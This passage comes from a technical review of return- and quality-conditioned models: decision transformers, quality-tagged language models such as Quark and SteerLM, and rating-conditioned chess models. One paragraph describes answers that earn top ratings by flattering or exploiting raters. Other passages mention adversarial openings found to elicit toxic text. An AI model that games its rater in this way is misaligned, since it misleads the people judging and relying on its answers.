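The drop could be severe. The table gives average scores when the target was an expert's return, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "revised" columns show the same models after changes to their training.

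| Robot and data | RvS | RvS, revised | Decision transformer | Decision transformer, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |

On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, asking RvS for expert performance made it do no better than random, but on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same request did no visible harm. Earlier users of RvS had avoided the problem by tuning the target for each task, but this takes trial runs in the environment, which learning from recordings is supposed to make unnecessary. Capping the target at the best recorded return doesn't fully solve the problem either, since on Walker with medium data, a target of 80 percent of that return worked better than the full return.

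The first change Nguyen and colleagues made, trajectory weighting, shows the network good episodes more often. They sort episodes into 20 bins by return and draw from each bin with probability

P(bin) ∝ f / (f + λ) × exp(−(best return − average return in bin) / κ)

where f is the share of episodes in the bin, λ is 0.01 for the robots, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Suppose that 1 percent of episodes are in a bin right at the top and half are in a bin 4κ lower. The top bin gets a weight of 0.5 and the other gets about 0.018, so training draws from the top bin about 28 times as often, although it holds a fiftieth as many episodes. Weighting improved RvS at high targets but did not stop the drop beyond the data.

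Conservative regularisation stopped performance from falling when the network was asked for a record score. During training, Nguyen and colleagues took the top 5 percent of episodes, added a random amount to their stated returns so that each at least matched the highest in the data, and penalised the network for departing from the recorded actions. In effect, this taught the network to respond to a request for a record score by imitating the best episodes. When they applied the penalty to all episodes instead, performance on the medium-replay data fell because the network also learned to respond to extreme requests with mediocre actions.

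Together, the two changes raised RvS's average score over nine robot datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. They made extreme requests safe, but the models still did not achieve the requested scores. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether strong generalisation beyond the data is possible.

### A target with little influence

The decision transformer may have stayed steady when the simpler network failed because of attention, which gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next prediction. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the model could give an unfamiliar target almost no weight and still choose a sensible action from the states. To test this, they merged each target with the state into a single token, so that the network could not use one without the other. The merged version followed its target much more closely, and its performance fell quickly once the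 target went beyond the data.

The robustness therefore has a drawback, which Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) measured in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. They trained an ordinary decision transformer on medium-replay data from a four-legged robot called Ant and examined the attention weights in its first layer. Most of the weight went to states and very little to returns. The robot also behaved much the same whatever the target return. When the target was low, the robot reached it early and kept earning reward, so the remaining return fell far below zero.

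For a range of tasks, Tanaka and colleagues tried seven evenly spaced targets, from near the bottom of the recorded returns to near the top, and measured the average distance between target and result. They scaled the targets from 0 to 100. A model that always scored 50, whatever the target, would have an average error of about 29. On the Ant task, the decision transformer's error was 23 with medium-replay data and 37 with medium data, which is worse than always scoring 50.

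These results partly agree with the close tracking reported in 2021. The earlier robot tests used medium-replay data, and Tanaka and colleagues also found small errors with that data, about 7 for HalfCheetah and 8 for Walker. The errors rose to 37 and 24 with medium data, where most episodes have similar returns. The Pong results are harder to reconcile, since Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 20 where Chen and colleagues had seen an almost perfect match.

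The redesigned model processes returns separately from states and actions. In one component, each state and action attends only to the recent returns-to-go. Another rescales each state and action by amounts computed from the return-to-go at the same step. The redesign cut the average error by 44.6 percent on the robots and by 65.5 percent on Atari games. For Ant with medium-replay data, the error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. For HalfCheetah with medium data, it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3, presumably because attending to the target can't help much when the data contain few examples of different scores.

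All of these targets were within the range of the data, so the test doesn't show how the redesigned model responds to a request for a record score. Nguyen and colleagues' result with merged tokens suggests it might be less robust. But when the aim was simply a high score, it did at least as well as the published decision transformer, and for Hopper with medium data it reached 93.7 compared with 67.6.

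### Asking for a high but plausible return

Instead of choosing one ambitious number in advance, one can let the model estimate which returns are realistic and then favour the high ones. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) does this at every step. The model predicts a probability for each possible return, given the play so far, and a program draws the target from an adjusted distribution:

P(target R) ∝ P(R | play so far) × exp(κ × (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

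The model then chooses an action for that target. The constant κ controls how strongly the procedure favours high returns.

Suppose that returns run from 0 to 100 and that the model gives a 70 percent chance to a return of 20, 29 percent to 60 and 1 percent to 100. With κ = 5, the adjusted chances are about 21, 63 and 16 percent. With κ = 10, the return of 100 becomes the most likely target, at 64 percent. But a return to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero, however large κ is. The target also adapts during play. If the player loses a life and 100 is no longer achievable, the model can switch to a lower target, whereas a fixed target of 100 would stay out of reach for the rest of the game.

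The procedure depends on good predictions and can still go wrong when a high return came from luck. But a person no longer has to guess the right target return for each game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) continues this work on choosing targets automatically.

Chen and colleagues had already used a similar method in a toy problem. They recorded 1,000 random walks on a network of 20 points and trained a model only on these walks to find short routes to a goal. At each point the model generated its own return-to-go, weighted strongly toward short routes. Its routes were nearly as short as possible. In 15.8 percent of cases, it joined parts of several recorded walks into a route that appeared in none of them.

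### Joining parts of different episodes

Researchers call this joining "stitching". It is the most plausible way for a model to set a real record using only actions it has seen, and decision transformers can't be relied on to do it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, give a very small example. A game has two moves, and each move is either "left", which earns 0, or "right", which earns 1. The data contain two episodes:

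| Episode | First move | Second move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left (0) | Right (1) | 1 |
| B | Right (1) | Left (0) | 1 |

Going right both times earns the highest return, 2. Both moves appear in the data, but never in the same episode. In training, a return-to-go of 1 at the start was followed equally often by left and by right, so the model learns to choose each half the time. Its response to a target of 2 depends on how it generalises. Zhou and colleagues assume that it falls back on what it learned for the same state, so it goes left half the time. An episode that begins with left can earn at most 1, so the average return then can't exceed 1.5. The model may still find the best route by chance, but asking for 2 doesn't make it more likely to go right first.

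For models without memory, they prove a stronger result that doesn't need that assumption. In a second game, the rewards for the first move are swapped, so left earns 1 and right earns 0, but the rewards for the second move stay the same. The best play is now left, then right. Suppose the recordings of this game contain one episode of right both times and one of left both times, each with a return of 1. A list of the return-to-go and action at each step, without the step number, is then the same for both games: left with 1, right with 1 twice, and left with 0. A method that learns only from that list must treat both games alike, so in at least one of them its average return falls at least 0.5 short of the best, even with more data of the same kind.

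Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in a maze. Half of the recorded episodes took a long detour to the goal, and the other half followed the start of the short route but stopped partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. A decision transformer averaged 57.2, close to the 54.0 from imitating the top tenth of episodes. The researchers then used the recordings to train a simulator of the maze and an imitator of the recorded behaviour. They ran the imitator in the simulator, kept the simulated episodes that beat the best recorded return, and trained a return-conditioned model on those. This model averaged 91.5. The high target was no longer out of distribution because the new training data contained better examples.

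*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler repair that changes only the target. At each step, the method sets the target to the best return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, or an estimate of it, instead of subtracting the reward just received from the previous target. In the two-move game, the target starts at 1, and the model chooses left or right with equal probability. After the first move, the target is 1 again because episode A earned 1 from there, so the model chooses right. The average return is 1.5. Under the usual rule, a target of 1 would drop to 0 after a successful first move, and the model would always finish with a return of 1.

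Liu and colleagues prove that the new targets do at least as well as any achievable target under the usual rule. In a deterministic environment, this is because the best return from each new state is never lower than what remained of the old target. Where chance is involved, the best recorded return may have been luck, and asking for it can lead to the same bad gambles as before. They also prove that a version that considers several steps together can find the best policy the recorded actions allow, which earns 2 in the two-move game. Finding that policy previously required methods that estimate action values.

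Even perfect stitching only reuses recorded actions. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) examines whether a model can find a better action than any it has seen in a given state. In a simple test, the decision transformer had little ability to do so. Models that also used a learned estimate of how good each action is could move beyond the recorded actions.

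## Do language models trained with quality tags write best under the top tag?

A quality tag guides text generation in roughly the way a target return guides play in a game. Models trained with quality tags write better under the top tag than without it, at least by the measure used to assign the tags. That measure is often much simpler than good writing, such as the absence of insults. Few researchers have tested whether the top tag also works better than the ones just below it.

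The best-known early system is CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019. Each of its training texts carried a control code based on information already available about the text, such as its web address or its section of Reddit (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, *Steerable by Design*, 2026). These codes identified a text's source rather than its quality, so someone who wanted careful prose had to know which source contained it.

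Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested how well CTRL and their own method, Quark, which uses graded tags, could make a model continue a text in a positive tone. After neutral openings, the older model GPT-2 did so half the time, CTRL 62 percent of the time and Quark 95 percent. After openings that tended to lead to a negative tone, the figures were 0, 19 and 47 percent, so even Quark failed to produce a positive continuation about half the time.

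### Marking every sentence as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text was code. They inserted a marker meaning "good" before each segment that scored at or above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model then trained on the marked text by ordinary next-token prediction. To get good text, they prompted the model with the good marker and set the probability of the bad marker to zero, so that the model couldn't switch partway through. They found that this worked substantially better with a marker on every segment than with a single code for a whole document.

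They tried the method on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. For the first task, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For the other two, programs counted violations per character, and a segment was good only if it had none. "Good" therefore meant free of one particular fault, so a dull or false sentence could still earn the marker.

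The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores, along with ordinary training that ignored them:

- Conditional training adds the good and bad markers.
- Filtering discards documents with a low average score.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring segments more weight.
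- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, after subtracting the score the model expected.

The markers offered the best overall compromise between clean text and general ability. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011 with the markers, and it was still falling when training ended. Filtering produced the cleanest Python, but it reduced ability more on two of the three tasks. Adding the markers earlier also helped. The personal-information score was 0.0013 when the markers were present from the beginning, 0.0018 when the researchers added them for the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they added them only near the end.

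When asked for good text, the model trained with markers was slightly better than the ordinary model at guessing the last word of a prose passage. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with test cases, its programs were correct less often than the ordinary model's, even though the good marker made its Python tidier.

This looks like a small case of caricature, though the test may have exaggerated it. Nearly every line of code had its own marker in training, but in the HumanEval test the researchers supplied one good marker at the start and blocked all later ones. The model therefore had to write in a format it had hardly seen.

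The rest of the text also influenced what the model with markers wrote. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for openings that would lead to bad continuations. After ten rounds, the worst opening for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the model with markers. For personal information, however, the model with markers had the worse result, scoring 0.058 on its worst openings, which were lists of email addresses, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. Its average over all the openings was still much better. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats alignment as conditioning a model on evidence about what people prefer. On that view, a marker is one piece of evidence, and a list of email addresses is strong evidence that another address comes next.

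### Five grades instead of two

A scale needs more than two markers to show whether the best text comes from the top or from somewhere below it. In the main experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote continuations of 85,000 prompts, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. A program then sorted them into five equal groups, from worst to best, and gave each group its own tag. The model trained on all five groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2. It then wrote new continuations under the top tag to add to the collection, and the cycle repeated.

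At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst tag to the best, so the top tag was the right one to request for this narrow goal. In the final test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 52 percent for GPT-2, 4.4 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 3.5 percent for the model under the top tag.

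The text remained fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts it, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. People who compared pairs of texts judged Quark's more fluent in 26 percent of cases and GPT-2's in 19 percent.

Much of the improvement came from repeating the cycle. In one variation, Lu and colleagues took every training sample from the original GPT-2 and none from the model writing under the top tag. The model still learned five tags, but the chance of a toxic continuation under the best one was 18.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the full method on the same prompts. The top tag marks the best fifth of the collected samples, so its quality depends on the whole collection, which each round improves. This agrees with the theory of success conditioning, in which a single round often gains little and many rounds can gain much more.

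The bad examples were useful too. When the model trained only on the best group, the chance of toxicity fell further, to 1.4 percent, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and a measure of variety in word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised too much of a small set of texts. Dividing the collection into more groups, which made the top group more exclusive, had a similar but milder effect, with lower toxicity and slightly worse language.

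### Asking for nine out of nine

Less toxicity is nearly always better. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied tags to something closer to what users mean by quality. They started with conversations that volunteers had rated for quality, helpfulness, humour, toxicity and three other attributes, and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. One model learned to predict these ratings and then labelled more conversations. A second model, with 43 billion parameters, learned to write replies from the user's message and a line of labels such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". The second model then wrote new replies with quality set to 9, the first model rated them, and the second trained on the rated replies.

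For the main test, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions against ChatGPT 3.5's, then a strong commercial system. A model trained on the same conversations without any labels earned 79.7 percent of ChatGPT's total. Adding the volunteers' ratings as labels raised this to 96.2 percent, and the full SteerLM method reached 104.2 percent. Human judges, who did not know which model wrote each answer, also favoured SteerLM over ChatGPT, with an estimated win rate of 59 percent.

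Those numbers show that requesting a 9 works better than having no labels, but not that it works better than requesting a 7, because the researchers tried intermediate settings only for toxicity and humour. Average toxicity rose with each increase in the setting, from 0.063 at 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9.

The results for humour were less orderly. Asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave an extensive list of activities at settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it gave the list and added a joke about brushing one's teeth. At 9 it joked, "By spending it with you, of course!" and suggested no activities. But when asked for a joke, the model told one only at 9, and at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. These are single examples, but they suggest that the best setting depends on the question even when the model follows its tags.

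The method may also be sensitive to how the model is trained. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted away from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version used different data and a different training schedule from the original, so the result is more a sign of this sensitivity than a failed replication.

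### Does a request for helpfulness make answers longer?

SteerLM's winning answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when it acts as a judge. SteerLM led its nearest rival by 74 points on a chess-style rating scale when GPT-4 judged and by 59 when humans did, so length probably explains part of the advantage, although people can be swayed by length too.

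Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, provide better evidence on where the length comes from. They collected 37,000 answers, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used these to train a 70-billion-parameter version of SteerLM. They then left out one label at a time. In each test they requested the maximum of every desirable attribute the model had learned, including verbosity. The first score below is GPT-4's grade out of 10 on a set of varied questions. The second is based on the probability the model gives to true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers.

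| Labels in training | GPT-4's grade | TruthfulQA | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| All except helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| All except correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| All except verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |
| None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

Asking for the maximum on every label roughly doubled the length of the answers, but the helpfulness label accounts for little of that increase. A model trained without that label gave answers that were 9 percent shorter and slightly more truthful. Raising the requested verbosity had a far larger effect, increasing the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The comparison is indirect because the models learned different labels. A direct test would hold verbosity fixed, raise the requested helpfulness from 0 to 4 in a single model, and measure length and accuracy.

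The model without a correctness label gave answers that read as if written for a slightly more advanced audience (the estimated school grade rose from 8.7 to 9.0), but they were less truthful and GPT-4 graded them lower. When a model has no separate label for correctness, asking it for high marks seems to bring out more of the language that usually accompanies high marks.

How much a helpfulness tag lengthens answers should depend on who gave the ratings. In the 2023 ratings, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness was 0.20. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a second set with at least three raters per answer and much longer answers, and the correlation was only 0.08. A model trained on the second set should learn only a weak link between helpfulness and length.

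### Is a top tag better than keeping only the best examples?

Quality labels can be used to tag all the training examples, so that the model can later be asked for the best, or to discard all but the best examples, so that no tag is needed. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, compared the two methods on conversations in which an agent helps a customer. A small language model first learned from the human agents' replies and then generated many replies. A program compared the meaning of each reply with that of the human agent's reply and scored it 1 if the two were close enough, and 0 otherwise.

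The researchers then trained one copy of the model on only the replies that scored 1. They trained another copy on all the replies, each tagged with its score, and asked it for replies with the top tag. Because there were only two scores, the top tag meant only that a reply was good enough. The table shows the percentage of new replies that were good enough after training on 20 percent and on 80 percent of the generated data.

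| Conversations | Original model | Only good replies (20% / 80%) | Top tag (20% / 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 27.6 | 28.1 / 30.7 | 29.9 / 32.1 |
| Hotels, trains and restaurants | 13.0 | 15.0 / 17.9 | 17.0 / 17.1 |
| Cinema tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 / 45.3 | 43.6 / 46.0 |

With little data, the tag beat the filter by up to two percentage points. With more data, the filter roughly caught up and did better on one of the three datasets. The gap was smaller still with a model four times as large, tested on the retail conversations, where the tag scored 33.4 percent and the filter 33.1. Sodhi and colleagues explain that the filter discards bad replies, which can help the model learn the boundary between good and bad, but add little once there are enough good replies. Similarly, decision transformers given a high target on the Key-to-Door puzzle did no better than models that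 imitated the successful episodes.

People who rated 100 examples from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human agent's replies also gave the tag the highest score, 2.36, compared with 2.27 for the filter and 1.98 for the original model. The improvements over the original were statistically significant. The tag and the filter also both beat the original model when the researchers let each model produce several replies and kept the best one. So the training did more than make the model reliably produce replies it could already have found in a few tries.

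However, the top tag raised the share of good replies by only about five percentage points at most, and in retail customer service two-thirds of the replies still weren't good. Even exact conditioning on the tag couldn't guarantee a good reply, because the model has to guess what the human agent would have written, and its score therefore depends partly on luck.

### How high a rating should one request?

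In the dialogue study, performance rose, peaked and then fell as Sodhi and colleagues raised the similarity a reply needed to count as good. At the strictest setting, only the human agent's own replies qualified, so training became ordinary imitation.

Raters' mistakes are another reason to ask for a moderately high rating instead of the top one. In an invented example, 100 recorded answers are rated 8 out of 10, of which 95 are good and 5 merely flatter the rater. Only 5 answers are rated 10, of which 1 is superb and 4 are flattery. A model that conditions exactly on an 8 will produce flattery 5 percent of the time, and one that conditions on a 10 will do so 80 percent of the time. If good writers regularly earn a certain rating, most ways of earning it are honest. An extreme rating is more likely to come from exploiting the rater, which is also the danger when developers train a model to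 push its score as high as possible. Asking for a moderate rating also gives more variety, because the model tries to reproduce the whole range of answers that got an 8 instead of settling on one formula.

This argument is plausible, but it is a weaker case for tags over reinforcement learning than it looks. Reinforcement learning doesn't usually find the highest-scoring text possible, and developers check the results for text that scores well without being good. Both methods also produce a model that assigns probabilities to the next token, so a program sampling from either model can stick to likely tokens or allow less likely ones. It is also unclear whether learning from high ratings preserves variety. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model, to imitate highly rated samples, and its answers were so repetitive that observers at first blamed reinforcement learning.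 However, OpenAI published few details of that training, and too many passes over the same data could also explain the repetition.

Asking for a moderate rating reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, flatterers already appear at a rating of 8. The rating that texts regularly attain can also rise if the developer repeats the process. Quark's top tag always covers a fifth of the collection, but after many rounds the collection consists largely of texts that the classifier scores highly. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this drift.

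None of the experiments with SteerLM or HelpSteer tested the argument directly. A direct test would mean asking one model for answers at ratings of 6, 7, 8 and 9 and having careful experts check them for errors and flattery. The humour example fits the idea that a high but ordinary setting can be better than the top one, but the toxicity results fit the opposite idea, perhaps because there are few ways to trick a classifier by being too polite.

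### A control that the text cannot overwrite

Recent work has focused on making the tags cover more and control the output more reliably. MeCo (Gao et al., 2025) gives a model information about the source of its training texts, as CTRL did. According to Castillo and colleagues, this makes pretraining more efficient and lets users steer the finished model, for example toward fewer harmful outputs.

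Without a source label, a model has to infer the source from the text so far, much as it infers the kind of author. In an example from Castillo and colleagues, a few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make such a model continue in that style, so whoever writes the text controls which source the model infers. A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't have to infer it. In practice, later text can still outweigh a tag in the same stream of tokens, as the lists of email addresses did.

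Their model, MANCELLE-3B, keeps the tags out of that stream. An encoder processes only the control signals, and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, but no information flows back, so the text cannot alter the signals. Each of the 844 signals has a description in ordinary language. Castillo and colleagues derived them from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style.

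During pretraining, a program works out which features are active in each stretch of a couple of hundred tokens and gives the encoder a selection of active and inactive ones. The decoder then uses these signals to predict the text. To make it rely on them, the researchers splice together pieces of text so that the preceding words are less useful for predicting what comes next. The model also learns to predict the features of the next stretch, so it can supply its own signals when nobody sets them.

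In tests, MANCELLE-3B responded more strongly to its controls than comparable open models did to prompts or direct changes to their internal activity, and its text remained fluent. It also kept to the requested behaviour when an adversary optimised the input to work against it. Compared with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a widely used model of about the same size, it was competitive on steering and much more resistant to such attacks, despite being trained on less than 5 percent as many tokens. A smaller version also outperformed a conventional model with the same training recipe and number of parameters, which makes it more likely that the separate channel caused the improvement.

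These tests measure whether a requested feature appears and whether it survives an attack, but not peak answer quality. A control could reliably produce tidy Python, for example, even if the program were wrong. Someone who wanted the best possible answer from MANCELLE-3B would also have to express "best" as a combination of the 844 signals. Castillo and colleagues offer a method that translates a one-sentence description into such a combination. On new concepts, the result's similarity to the combination they obtained from labelled examples averaged 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is much better than the 0.03 they got by simply matching descriptions, but still low enough that a request for excellence could be translated into something else.

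## What does a skill rating change inside a chess model?

Some chess models take a player's rating as an input, and the rating acts as a quality tag with a wide numerical range. Raising it improves their play, but a model asked for grandmaster strength has fallen well short of it when choosing moves without looking ahead. In the model that researchers have examined most closely, a low rating changes which move the model picks but leaves its internal representation of simple facts about the board intact.

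### Why chess suits the question

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maia-2* that some players on the same website are 2,600 points apart. Every recorded game comes with both players' ratings, so nobody has to label its quality by hand.

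Chess engines such as Stockfish, which are far stronger than any person, can also grade each move by how much it changes the chance of winning, regardless of style. A model that played flashy sacrifices because grandmasters are famous for them would lose its pieces and get bad grades, so a caricature of skill is much easier to detect in chess than in an essay.

Ratings only compare players within the same pool. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) warns that its tournament ratings can't be compared with those of Lichess, the website that supplies most of the training games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites a chess transformer whose rating differs by about 600 points depending on whether it plays people or engines.

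### Skill that a model infers from the game

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character and never received the players' ratings.

Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, using the larger model's activity in the middle of a game. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 percent, so training accounts for much of the signal but not all. Karvonen's result is better evidence than Andreas's experiment that a text predictor estimates its author's skill, and not just the author's beliefs.

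To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen then added this difference, a "skill vector", to the model's activity to raise the apparent skill, or subtracted it to lower the apparent skill. The table shows the larger model's win percentage against Stockfish's weakest setting (roughly 1300 Elo), over 5,000 games in each condition.

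| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

Adding the vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6 after a random start but raised it by less than three percentage points after a normal one. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like beginners' play, so a good predictor continues with more beginners' moves. The probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this. If so, the vector corrects a mistaken inference about who is playing. A normal game has no such mistake to correct, and the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already better than the model.

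If that is right, asking for skill helps more when the preceding text makes the author look less skilled. A user who pastes in broken code might gain a lot by asking, while one who starts with no earlier text might gain almost nothing. The vector raised the win rate only to 43.2 percent, still far below 69.6 percent, perhaps because the positions were unfamiliar or because a single vector is a crude correction.

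Even a model trained on grandmasters' games can fall far short of grandmaster strength. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of Karvonen's larger model, each on the games of a single grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen. The games had an average rating of 2,817. Every copy beat the original, but they scored only about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest setting, where a real grandmaster would score almost 1. Some of the shortfall came from a rule that an illegal move lost the game immediately.

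### Asking for a rating of 2500

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built Allie, a chess model that receives both players' ratings before the first move (*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, 2024). They trained it on 91 million fast Lichess games, selected so that each rating band was about equally common.

A separate token for every rating would have had few games to learn from, and nothing would have marked 1500 and 1505 as nearly the same. Allie therefore has only two learned tokens, a weak one that stands for 500 and a strong one that stands for 3000, and blends them:

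rating token = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − rating) / 2500

A rating of 2500 is 20 percent weak and 80 percent strong.

The researchers tested several versions of Allie and an older model in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table shows how well each version of Allie performed against opponents rated around 2500, which is usually considered grandmaster level.

| Requested rating | How Allie chose its moves | Performance |
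|---|---|---|
| The opponent's | Drew from its predicted probabilities | 2136 |
| 2500 | Took the most probable move | 2260 |
| The opponent's | Searched ahead, with equal effort on every move | 2318 |
| The opponent's | Searched ahead, with more effort on hard moves | 2528 |

Without search, the version that matched its opponent's rating was roughly even with players up to about 2100. Above that, setting a higher rating no longer produced play at that level. Players rated over 2400 beat the version set to 2500 in three-quarters of their games, although the training data contained games at that level. None of these versions was set to the top of the scale, 3000.

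Part of the gain from 2136 to 2260 probably comes from choosing the most probable move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Transcendence*, using models that received no ratings. Models trained only on players rated below 1000 or below 1300 played at about 1500 when they nearly always took the most probable move. This happens because weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most common move works like a majority vote. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, possibly because their moves were less varied. A model can therefore beat everyone in its data without a quality tag if their mistakes are different enough to cancel out.

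Search made a larger difference for Allie. At each turn, a program followed promising moves several steps ahead, using Allie's predictions of what would be played and who would win. Both versions with search explored 50 continuations per move on average, but the better one explored more of them in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. The network's weights were the same throughout. So Allie's predictions were good enough to support grandmaster-level play, but asking for a 2500 rating didn't produce it without search.

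### Can a rating replace calculation?

An expert may find a sacrifice by calculating eight moves ahead, but the game record includes the sacrifice and not the calculation. A model that picks each move in a single pass has to recognise from the board that the sacrifice works. A high rating makes expert moves more probable in general, but it doesn't give the network extra steps to work out which move an expert would find in a given position.

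Training strongly affects how much calculation a single pass can replace. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the moves that the engine Leela Chess Zero chose in games against itself, after examining 600 positions per turn. When the network chose each move in a single pass, it solved 93.5 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles and earned a rating of 2374 in a tournament of programs. When it evaluated the result of every legal move and chose the best, which took about 20 times the computation, it solved 97.2 percent and reached 2466.

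Recognition can therefore replace a lot of search if the training examples come from search. Allie learned from people's fast games, including their mistakes, and its creators found that more data would have helped it more than a larger network. Its shortfall at 2500 may be due as much to those examples as to its lack of calculation. Changing the rating it is given during play could not make up for either.

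Requests for ratings outside the range of the data again have unpredictable results. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3, a family of models that predict human moves. It blends two learned vectors for ratings of 0 and 5000, though nobody has a rating near 5000. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) adds a text encoder to a strong, frozen Leela network so that users can ask for a rating in plain English. Its data contained no player rated below 600. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below that, the model drifted back toward *stronger* play, probably because of the frozen network. Small changes in the wording of a request could also noticeably change the moves.

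### Knowledge held and knowledge used

When a low rating makes a chess model blunder, the model may fail to represent what matters on the board, or it may still represent the danger and play a bad move anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which happens in Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues trained to predict human moves.

Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's rating while holding the opponent's fixed altered the predicted move in at most about 22 percent of positions.

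Jiao and colleagues found 1.15 million positions in which the rating clearly mattered. In each one, Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating, chose the best move at the highest, and switched from worse moves to the best one only once as the rating rose. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They also wrote programs that check a position for 172 chess concepts. Most concern threats on a particular square, such as whether the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks (one piece attacking two more valuable ones), pins, open files and the safety of the king and queen. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the low-rating moves failed to handle at least one concept that the high-rating moves handled correctly.

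For each concept and rating, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect the concept in Maia-2's internal activity. The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a typical concept, the standard deviation in accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the top rating still reached about 93 percent when tested at the lowest. So when Maia-2 left a piece hanging at a low rating, its internal activity usually still encoded that the piece was in danger.

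Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. Its first stage processes the board without any rating, and the rating only affects later stages. Simple facts about the current position therefore start out the same at every rating. Tang and colleagues had also run probes on Maia-2. They could detect the presence of two bishops equally well at every rating, but the model's activity matched Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, a more demanding quantity, more closely at higher ratings. A low rating may therefore weaken the model's judgement of a position without removing facts about it. Jiao and colleagues couldn't test planning over several moves because the 172 concepts don't include it.

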